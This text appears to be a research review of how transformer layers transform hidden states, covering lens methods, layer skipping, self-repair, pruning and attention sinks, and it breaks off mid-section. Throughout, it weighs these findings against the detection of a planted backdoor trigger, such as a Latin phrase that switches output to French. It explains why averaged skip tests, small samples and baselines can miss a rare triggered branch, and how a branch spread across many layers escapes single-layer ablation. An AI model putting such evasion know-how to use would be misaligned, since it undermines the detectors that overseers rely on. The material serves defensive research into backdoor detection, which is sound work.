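*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged. The tuned lens differs from both because its map is trained to predict the output and does not measure how the state affects it.

On a prompt that the model answered with "red", the top readings of the Jacobian lens changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. "Mars" is a step towards the answer, but it is not a rough version of "red". This step does not fit the refinement hypothesis if refinement means that every layer improves one shared estimate of the next token. It fits only a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a layer may also prepare information that a later layer uses to improve the estimate.

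The same forward pass can also look like an early, gradual approach to the output or a late jump, depending on which of the two lenses is used. With the Jacobian lens, agreement with the model's next token was near zero through most of the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped steeply in the last few. The tuned lens matched the final output better than either of the other lenses at every depth, as expected from its training.

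The intermediate concepts affect what the model does. On multi-step problems, removing the Jacobian-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for it. This is better evidence than the readout alone, because a lens can display a word the model never uses.

It is less clear how well the method works on other models. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that even the best version of the lens had a median rank of about 400 in GPT-2's early layers, roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. On another metric, the lens scored well only because it returned filler, another case in which common tokens inflated a lens's score. Its top five contained only commas, spaces and similar tokens, and just nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's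 Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, nonetheless finds the evidence for intermediate variables compelling and calls the lens useful but limited. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model, so the failure limits how widely the method applies more than it undermines the Claude results.

### What refinement predicts about layer updates

This evidence supports a modest version of refinement. Updates should point slightly against the gradient on average, predictions read from later layers should usually be closer to the final one, and neighbouring layers should use similar coordinates. This version doesn't specify how large an update should be or require every update to help.

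Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe "erasure", in which one component raises a token's score and a later one partly cancels the increase. If the first adds 1 to the score and the second subtracts 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. One of these updates, taken alone, moves away from the final answer, but the two together may produce a better estimate than the first.

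Rushing and Nanda found evidence for and against the refinement hypothesis. In its favour, some attention heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input in advance. For one head in GPT2-Medium, the drop was proportional to the amount added. We would expect this if several heads can do the same job and each does less once the job is done. Against the hypothesis, heads that carry information from the previous token, and induction heads, do not seem to have later heads that take over when they fail, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. Some known circuits also depend on specialised heads that the model does not easily duplicate across layers. They conclude that many heads may not be doing iterative work.

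A specialised step can be hard to see within an update that looks ordinary overall. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximates each update with a function of the current token's state alone. The approximation points in almost the same direction as the full update, but the part it misses often points in a quite different direction, more than 60 degrees away for many tokens. In four Pythia models, larger approximation errors also tended to come with larger effects on the output, with average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. The correlation was only 0.32 in distilgpt2.

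The approximation leaves out what attention brings in from other tokens, so it misses the effect of a trigger, such as an earlier Latin phrase, when that effect first reaches the last position. Even then, the full update can point in almost the same direction as usual.

Averages over ordinary text are also weak evidence about rare inputs. The Pythia test covered only about 8,000 sequences. A model's layers could change the prediction in a direction that lowers the loss on all of them and still process a rare trigger phrase in a completely different way.

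A hidden trigger also doesn't have to violate the gradient argument. In the poisoned training examples, the correct continuation after the Latin phrase is French, so layer updates that make French more likely lower the training loss on those examples. For the trained model, switching to French is refinement towards the planted answer. Someone who expects English and computes the gradient for an English continuation would see the same updates raising the loss. A defender would need to know the planted answer to compute the gradient that shows them lowering it.

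## What happens when layers are skipped, deleted or swapped

Lenses and gradients show what a layer writes into the residual stream, but not whether the model's output depends on it. To test that, researchers remove a layer or change its position, then compare the new output with the original. If layers refine a shared estimate in small steps, removing one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers should do little harm.

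### Removing or moving one layer

Layer skipping sets h(l+1) = h(l), so the layer adds nothing and the next layer receives the earlier state. Many papers call this deletion, dropping or zero ablation. A swap keeps both layers and reverses their order. Let A(h) and B(h) be the updates that two neighbouring layers compute from a state h. The state after both layers is then

normal: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

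swapped: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

A skipped: h + B(h)

The first two results are equal if neither layer's update depends on what the other has written. Skipping A also removes A's own contribution, so it can do harm even when the two layers are independent.

Lad and colleagues tried skipping each layer and swapping neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy, which depends only on the most probable token. Swapping neighbours did less damage than skipping a layer. The first layer was indispensable in every model. Skipping it made the predictions very uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, which puts each token into a form the other layers can use. Swapping the last two layers was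 similarly destructive in some models, but not in GPT-2.

A layer can still matter even at the best of these figures. If the top prediction stays the same for 95% of tokens, it changes for one in twenty, and at 72% it changes for more than one in four. The measure also doesn't count changes in the probabilities that leave the same token on top.

Neighbouring layers may be replaceable because they do similar things. *SHARP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 2 7B by replacing one layer's MLP with a copy of the previous layer's. Except at the first and last layers, most replacements hardly raised perplexity, even though the weights of neighbouring MLPs differ greatly. The two MLPs may have similar effects on the texts tested despite their different weights, or the replaced MLP may have had little effect on those texts.

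### Four proposed stages

Skipping does different amounts of damage at different depths, and CKA shows blocks of adjacent layers with similar states. From this, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; skipping the first layer is catastrophic |
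| Feature engineering | Build up features such as a word's meaning in context | Classifiers read word meaning best from middle layers, while the logit lens still shows an uncertain prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, the lens prediction narrows and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common, and MLP outputs grow |

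The evidence for the first and third stages is more direct. For the first, they found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that carries information from the earlier fragments of a long word to its last fragment. For the third, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from internal states, to tell whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that used several promoting and suppressing neurons did better than probes that used only one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the information is spread over many neurons, but not that the model combines them the way the probe does.

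To test the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made the final prediction more certain than in the intact model, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Both results fit the idea that late layers sharpen an existing prediction.

The evidence for refinement from the swaps is more mixed. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, when a second-stage MLP was moved into its neighbour's position, its output was closer to the neighbour's usual output than to its own, as expected if the layers are interchangeable refinement steps. Third-stage MLPs kept producing their usual output after being moved, and that output was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' output, which suggests specialised roles.

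Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow a different path from the average. The stages therefore describe typical text, and a token that doesn't fit them may still be harmless.

### Two halves of a large model

Csordás and colleagues studied what layers contribute in much larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their main measurements used ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to missing layers.

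They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the state it is added to. This ratio stayed fairly level through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between update and state was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative until it turned positive at about the same depth as the drop. They interpret this change as the model switching from erasing existing features to strengthening them.

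To see which layers depend on which, they skipped a layer s, let the change run through the rest of the model, and recorded how much each later update changed:

effect of s on l = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is the normal update of layer l, and ū(l) is its update after the skip. If the normal update is 2 units long and the skip changes it by a vector of length 0.5, the effect is 0.25. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

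Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less but affected the output probabilities about as much. So the late layers matter for the prediction but work largely independently of one another.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had almost no effect on the updates at those tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top, and much less effect on the predictions there than skipping one in the first half. If the late layers computed intermediate results for future tokens to use, skipping them should have done more damage. Also from about the middle onwards, the logit lens prediction moved closer to the final prediction,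 and the two shared more of their five most probable tokens. These measurements are much stronger evidence of refinement in the second half than in the first.

Csordás and colleagues took the maximum effect over all positions and problems because a late layer might be used only rarely, when a deep computation requires it, and an average would hide such a case. Using the maximum also strengthens their negative result for the text they tested, since even the largest effect of the late layers on future tokens was small. But they tested only ten problems, so the maximum could miss effects that occur only in other problems.

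The pattern varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved much like the 70B model. In the Qwen 3 series, the updates of later layers shrank less. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Until around layer 40, its layers seemed to add information without using what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. A single layer near that point then moved most of the accumulated information to later tokens. A detector built on the assumption that every layer makes a similar, modest contribution would have to learn that this layer is normal in this model.

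Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen 2.5 14B and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers, though the result comes from a single pair of models.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps within one forward pass, a later step has to wait for the result of an earlier one, so a longer chain of steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

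d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured by its effect on future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If four layers matter equally, it is 2.5; if only the fourth matters, it is 4.

The score did not rise with problem difficulty in MATH, a set of harder mathematics questions, or with the number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts together. Each level had 20 examples. Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens stayed important until about the middle of the model, and the tokens for later steps did not stay important for more layers than the others. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear.

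*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends the study to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines effective depth as the point where the model changes from building features to refining a prediction, and locates that point in three ways: where the cosine between update and state turns positive, where the lens divergence falls to half its maximum, and where the lens shares enough top tokens with the final output. Effective depth stayed a roughly constant fraction of total depth across model sizes and task difficulty. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth.

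But the three definitions agree poorly. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, they put the change at 73%, 91% and 94% of the model's depth. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence measure put it at 75% on everyday language questions, 7% on GSM8K and 89% on competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. A modest shift in depth could go undetected with measures this noisy.

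*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled task and reached a partly different answer. Its prompts describe a chain of family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and end just before the word that relates the first person to the last. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it in one forward pass, and the number of relations sets the difficulty. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had combined measurements over many answer tokens, some of which may have been easy.

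In most smaller models, the correct answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer for short and long chains. In the largest ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared several layers earlier for short chains. Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in the story and used activation patching to restore the original state at a single token and layer. If this brought back the original answer, information about the relation had to pass through that state. Models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence in pretrained models limited, but it was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they had trained further on the task, especially when this training did not try to preserve general language ability.

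Some late layers did not improve the answer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the correct answer to up to half of the ten-relation problems at intermediate layers, but only about 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the unusual prompt format was partly responsible.

Training also affects how models use their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and found that they did use more layers for later steps. The effect was larger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. They based this part of the study on a few examples inspected by hand.

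The disagreement matters for detection because a model that always used its layers in the same way would provide a stable baseline. If harder questions shift computation to other layers, even slightly, a harmless but difficult prompt can differ from a baseline built on easy prompts.

### Self-repair

A small change in the output after a skip does not prove that the skipped layer did little. Later components may have made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measured it for single attention heads. They first computed a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds straight to the score of the correct next token, ignoring any use that later layers make of it. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the actual change in the score:

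self-repair = (change in score) − (change in direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing that contribution lowers the final score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the final score would estimate the head's direct contribution at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads, across several model families and on ordinary text. They cite earlier work that found the same compensation after removing entire layers, which is closer to layer skipping.

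Part of the repair comes from the last normalisation, which divides the state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the state shortens the state, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. If the correct token's score is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls by 2%, the new score is 9.5 / 0.98 = 9.69. This is a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its behaviour. On average, this effect could account for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication.

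Another part comes from erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. Removing the earlier component also removes what the later one would cancel, so the score falls by less than the earlier component had added. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of one particular head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt.

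Self-repair is incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it can be almost absent on one token and exceed the lost contribution on another, in which case removing the head improves the prediction. A fixed factor therefore cannot correct the results of skipping experiments.

Skipping can also make a layer look more important than it is, because it gives later layers a state that normal inputs might never produce. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar state rather than from losing what the layer computed. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, as skipping does to a whole layer, because it disturbs the length of the state the most.

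### Removing several layers permanently

Depth pruning removes layers permanently to make a model smaller and faster. It is a harsher test of whether layers are redundant than skipping a single layer, and the result depends heavily on the task.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the remaining layers on answers from the original model. One method removed the layers that changed the hidden state's direction least, and another removed layers from the end. After this training, a pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out a solution.

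The loss in mathematics was much harder to repair. In a further test, they retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems, which should favour recovery on that benchmark:

| Model | Original GSM8K accuracy | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral 7B recovered to only 11.3%, from an original 46.1%.

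When a model writes out a solution, one early mistake can spoil the rest. To separate this from the loss of a particular skill, Shrestha and colleagues asked for the answer to simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first answer token. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. Other layers mattered for other skills. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close brackets correctly in computer code, while summarisation survived the loss of most single layers in all three models. Without layer 24, Mistral still gave correct answers but produced rambling text afterwards.

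Minitron, a publicly released model, shows a similar loss after far more retraining. Its developers removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues trained it further and still found large deficits in simple arithmetic. Minitron differs from their own pruned models in several other ways, so they treat this result as suggestive. They do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

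Tests on other benchmarks gave similar results. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing a critical layer from Qwen 2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B cut performance in mathematics by 60 to 80%, compared with at most 10 to 30% on questions about facts. The size of the drop also depends on the test's format. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions by at most six percentage points. A model can get such a question right by ranking the given answers, without carrying out the full calculation.

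A layer that can be skipped on its own may be needed when its neighbours are skipped too. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. The model retained 94% of its GSM8K performance when no two skipped layers were adjacent, but only 40% when consecutive layers could be skipped.

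These results change how we should interpret the robustness of middle layers reported by Lad and colleagues. Removing a middle layer can have little effect on a model's performance on general text, but the same kind of loss can destroy a specific ability, such as adding single-digit numbers. Researchers noticed this because the benchmarks include arithmetic.

### Layers that models skip or repeat by design

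Some models skip layers as part of their normal operation. In learned layer skipping, a small component called a router reads the current state and decides whether a token goes through the next layer or passes it by. In symbols,

h(l+1) = h(l) + r·u(l)

where the router sets r to 1 or 0. *Mixture-of-Recursions*, which Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, cite as related work, applies the idea to repetition, and the model learns how many times to process each token.

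This routing is openly conditional computation, in the engineering sense, but it still affects measurements of layer updates. At a layer that half the tokens bypass, half the updates are exactly zero and the rest are their usual size, so a sharp difference between the two groups is normal. A log of the router's decisions does not capture everything conditional in such a model, because a hidden trigger can act inside the layers that do run.

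Looped models repeat layers by design. Kapl and colleagues built one that applies the same four layers six times, so it runs 24 steps with only four layers' weights. Another version has four separate layers at the start and four at the end, and loops only the middle. They compared both with an ordinary 24-layer model and a depth-grown one. A depth-grown model starts training with few layers, and copies of the middle ones are inserted as training proceeds. The copies' weights can then diverge, so the finished model has the same architecture as an ordinary one.

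The looped and depth-grown models relied on their later layers more than the ordinary model did. Their depth scores were higher, and their predictions kept changing until later in the forward pass. The tendency Csordás and colleagues found, for the second half of the layers to mostly refine the prediction, therefore depends on how developers train a transformer.

The size of attention's contribution also rose and fell in a cycle of four layers in both kinds of model. In the depth-grown model and the one with a looped middle, one layer in every four drew directly on most of the layers before it. This regularity is unsurprising in a looped model, which runs the same four layers repeatedly, but more surprising in the depth-grown model, where each layer has its own weights. Two models with identical architecture can therefore have quite different normal patterns of change, and a baseline taken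 from one would be wrong for the other.

Swapping one pair of middle layers damaged the fully looped model much more than the others. A looped model with separate layers at the start and end was about as robust to swapping as the ordinary model. Sensitivity to layer order is therefore not evidence of a hidden trigger, since a harmless design choice can produce it.

### Why robustness cannot rule out a rare branch

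Suppose a layer does nothing useful except on one input in 10,000, where it is essential. Without it, the loss on that input rises by 5 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. This is a severe failure: the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 150, for example from 90% to 0.6%. The average loss over all inputs rises by

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 nats

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rises by 0.05%, for example from 10 to 10.005. The share of unchanged top predictions falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. The layer looks redundant by any of the averages in these studies.

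More data is of limited help, because skipping a layer also raises or lowers the loss a little on ordinary tokens. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, their average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.5 / √1,000,000 = 0.0005 nats, as large as the effect of the branch. Most real layers are also useful on ordinary text. If skipping one would raise the average loss by 0.05 nats even without the rare branch, the branch adds only 1% to that.

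Taking the maximum over inputs keeps a rare large effect from being averaged away. Suppose skipping a layer raises the loss by 0.1 nats on 9,999 inputs and by 5 nats on one. The mean is about 0.1005, but the maximum is 5. Csordás and colleagues used maxima, which can reveal such cases, but a single odd token can also determine the result. Their measure divides by the length of the normal update, so a token with a very short update can produce a large value even when the change itself is small. The maximum also tends to grow with the size of the sample.

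Above all, taking the maximum over a sample can only reveal a case that the sample contains. Ten random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of including one that occurs once in 10,000. The chance may be near zero for a planted trigger, because a set of grade-school mathematics problems will not contain the trigger phrase. Some detectors skip layers separately for every incoming prompt, which at least removes the need to have the trigger in a test set.

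Even with the trigger present, skipping one layer at a time can miss a branch that is spread over many layers. Suppose fourteen layers each move the state half a unit towards French, and six units are enough to switch the language. Skipping any one layer leaves 6.5 of the 7 units, so the model still answers in French.

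## Sharp changes between layers on ordinary text

Skipping layers can miss a branch that rarely runs. Looking for unusually large layer updates can produce false positives, because harmless text causes them too. Some appear at the same layer whatever the prompt, while others depend on the prompt's words, task or language.

### Joining pieces of words

Lad and colleagues describe a detokenization stage in which the first layers join fragments of words. The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues in 2022. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage's team found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

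Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B recovers words from fragments. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and compared the state at the last fragment with the state of the intact word near the end of the model. A cosine similarity close to 1 means that the model recovered the word. The similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

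They then used activation patching to find the components responsible. They copied the second layer's attention output from a successful run into a failed run that ended in the same fragment. This moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other word, more than patching any other single component did. When the two words shared their first fragment instead, patching attention did almost nothing, and patching the second layer's MLP moved the run 53% of the way. So attention brings a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment.

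With ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same attention patch closed only 6% of the gap, versus 51% for split words on a comparable measure. The second layer's update at a token therefore depends on whether the token completes a word, so a rare surname or a misspelling could produce an unusual update. A large rotation this early would not be suspicious in itself, since Liu and colleagues found that the first layer rotates the state by nearly 90 degrees.

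A change can happen mostly in one layer without being all-or-nothing. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests that models retrieve whole-word representations from the MLPs. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the second layer's MLP output from zero to its normal size, the match with the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the threshold one might expect from a lookup that either succeeds or fails.

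The number of layers detokenization takes depends on the word and the model. Words split into three fragments took about three more layers than words split into two. Across twelve models, detokenization occupied the first 6 to 30% of the layers, and this share depended more on how a model encodes token positions than on its size. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) found three different layer-by-layer patterns among five model families.

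### Very large activations and attention sinks

The biggest jumps on ordinary text occur at the first token. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found two coordinates that suddenly reach sizes of about 2,600 and 1,500 at layer 2, when the median size is about 0.2. They stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the rise to one or two early layers and the fall to a few late ones, which add values of similar size and opposite sign:

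| Model | Number of layers | Layers that add the large values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In the early layer, the MLP's output in the affected coordinates is roughly

λ(s·h)²

where h is the normalised state, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Because of the square, a state whose cosine with s is 0.9 gets a response 324 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05. This is a conditional mechanism with a narrow condition, and it runs on harmless prompts all the time. Almost any token meets the condition in first position. It can attend only to itself there, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. In each of seven models, more than 98%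 of the vocabulary produced the large values when placed first.

Suppose the first token's state has length 1 and the layer adds an update of length 1,000 at right angles to it. The update's relative length is then 1,000, and the cosine of adjacent states falls to 0.001. In the following layers, an ordinary update is tiny beside the enlarged state, so the relative length stays near 0 and the cosine of adjacent states stays near 1. When a late layer cancels the large values, the relative length is close to 1 and the cosine between update and state is close to −1.

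These changes can look normal by the standardised distance because the large values hardly vary between prompts. Over 100 texts, Sun and colleagues measured a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 for the largest value. Fixing the large values at their means left the model's perplexity unchanged, while setting them to zero ruined its performance, so the model seems to use them as constants. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that once the large values have appeared in Qwen3-4B, the first token's state keeps almost the same direction across prompts and later layers.

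However, this works only if the baseline matches the token. Suppose that in some coordinate, one calibration token in 100 has a value of 2,500 and the rest are near zero. The mean is then 25 and the standard deviation about 249, so every harmless token with the large value scores about 10 in that coordinate. Which tokens carry such values depends on the model. Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in GPT-2. In Llama 2 7B they also found them on the first full stop or newline, and in Mixtral even on words such as "and" and "of". A detector that checks only the last token could therefore register a jump in Llama 2 7B just because a short prompt ends with its only full stop.

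The large values also affect the other tokens, because many attention heads start attending mostly to the token that carries them, called an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed the connection in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token. That token was normally a sink for between 85 and 100% of heads, but for none after the removal. A head that attends to the sink copies almost nothing from it, so it contributes little to the layer update.

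Sinks appear at the same layer for every prompt, but their strength varies. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the web texts with the strongest and weakest sinks out of 20,000, they found the difference in the middle and last layers. Some heads there are inactive on most prompts and become active on particular ones. It would be hard to distinguish such a head from one that belongs to a planted trigger by its activity alone.

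The large values also distort measures of how varied the states in a prompt are. When one state is much larger than the rest, a single direction accounts for almost all of the total squared length, and the measured variety drops sharply. Researchers call the layers where this happens a compression valley. The measure would fall just as sharply if the other states had not changed at all, so despite the name, the drop does not by itself show that the model is compressing the text.

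### The last layers and the output language

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe another general change in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The states of ordinary tokens grow sharply, and the first token's state goes from more than 1,000 times as long as theirs to less than ten times as long. Many heads stop attending to the sink and attend to the current token or the one before it. Under the logit lens, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and several models improved most steeply in this last phase. Long updates and large changes in the lens prediction are therefore normal in these layers, as we would expect from the sharpening stage that Lad and colleagues propose.

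Late layers may also change how they encode a property of the text. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-Krikri-8B, a model for Greek and English. In Greek the verb can come before or after the subject without changing the meaning, so the researchers built 128 sentences in pairs that differed only in the word order of a relative clause. Around layer 22, the coefficients of the word-order probes changed sign. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 and applied to earlier layers ranked the two orders the wrong way round more often than chance.

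They conclude that late layers recode sentences towards the standard order, but the evidence for this is weak. Their main figure is that the late probe, when applied to early layers, labelled 99.3% of the non-standard sentences as standard. But it also labelled 98.0% of the standard sentences that way, so it barely distinguished the two. Its input was only four summary statistics per layer, and probes trained on the final layers did little better than chance even on those layers. The sign change did recur with 1,024 sentences and in two related models, so some change of format is likely, at least for this construction.

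In a common account of multilingual models, early layers turn the input language into a partly shared representation, middle layers work in it, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. *Test, then Route* found that models test if-then rules in their middle layers in all six languages, which fits this account. The Greek study does not test this account, because it compares word orders within one language. If the account is right, a harmless request to translate a sentence into French would produce a late shift towards French words, which a lens could show as a jump.

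### Differences between tasks and meanings

Pandey and colleagues measured how the path of hidden states through the layers varies with the type of prompt. They ran 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, 30 in each of five groups, through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine similarity between states in adjacent layers had a three-part profile. In GPT-2 it was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. In untrained models it stayed above 0.92 throughout, so the uneven profile comes from training.

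The path also turned more than twice as sharply on average for multi-step reasoning as for prompts that varied only in wording. Analogies fell in between, at 31 to 35 degrees, although the abstract gives them the same range as reasoning. The sharpest turns came 20 to 45% of the way through the model's layers. If these numbers hold, changing the task can greatly change a measure that a detector might use, even without a trigger.

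The hidden states of ambiguous words separated gradually according to context. For pairs such as "river bank" and "savings bank", the distance between the two states at the same layer grew from 0.11 to 0.67 in GPT-2, starting about a fifth of the way through the layers. So a large difference between two prompts at one layer does not imply a jump at that layer.

These figures warrant caution because the largest model has only 1.5 billion parameters, the prompts are few and short, and the study shows correlations rather than causes. The caption that mentions "mock data" belongs to the figure on ambiguous words. The middle-layer cosines are also hard to reconcile with the large first-token values that Sun and colleagues found in GPT-2. Suppose the first token's state in a ten-token prompt is 50 times as long as each of the others, and the other nine all turn together by a right angle. The cosine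 of the averaged states would still be 0.97, well above the reported 0.70 to 0.85.

*Tracing Representation Progression* found a steadier pattern, in which closer layers have more similar states, in image models and in CLIP, which links images and text. It used generative language models mainly to test how early the final prediction can be read. It also subtracted the average over all samples from the states at each layer, which removes any jump that every sample shares, whereas Pandey and colleagues left such jumps in.

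*Tracing Representation Progression* proves that the state's cosine with the final state always rises, assuming that the state travels in a straight line from the first layer to the last. The paper acknowledges that real models may not satisfy this assumption exactly, and the large turning angles that Liu and colleagues measured in language models suggest that they don't.

Even along a straight path, steps can differ widely in size. If the first and last states have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine with the last state is 0.39 after 30% of the distance and 0.83 after 60%. A single layer could move the state from the first of these points to the second, and the cosine would still rise at every layer.

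Sharp changes can also remain after averages are subtracted. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) used CKA, which subtracts the mean, to compare adjacent layers of a 12-layer image model, and found a dip in similarity between layers 4 and 5. The result comes from a single small model, but it shows that steady convergence is not a general rule, even for images.

### A board that becomes readable at layer 4

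Some abrupt changes reflect a normal step in solving a problem. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on written-out solutions to 2.7 million sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. They then trained 243 probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, to read from the state whether that digit was already present there.

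Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at all four. The model also uses this representation. When Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the state to indicate that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell about to receive it, the model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. The effect was largest at layer 4.

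The strict scoring may exaggerate how abrupt the change is. A digit counted as correct only if the probes were right about all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all 27 are right only 6% of the time. If each is right 99.9% of the time, all 27 are right 97% of the time. A moderate improvement in each answer can therefore look like a jump from failure to success. The study also doesn't report how large the layer update was, so a change in what probes can read need not mean that the state changed much.

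Later in a solution, the probes' accuracy fell towards zero, yet their AUC stayed at 1 in the middle layers. The representation stayed the same, but as the grid filled up, almost every digit was present almost everywhere, and thresholds learned on emptier grids no longer worked. A detector that learned its threshold from short or simple prompts could fail on longer ones for the same reason.

### What a baseline can subtract

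For a prompt x, we can split the update at layer l into the average over harmless prompts and the rest:

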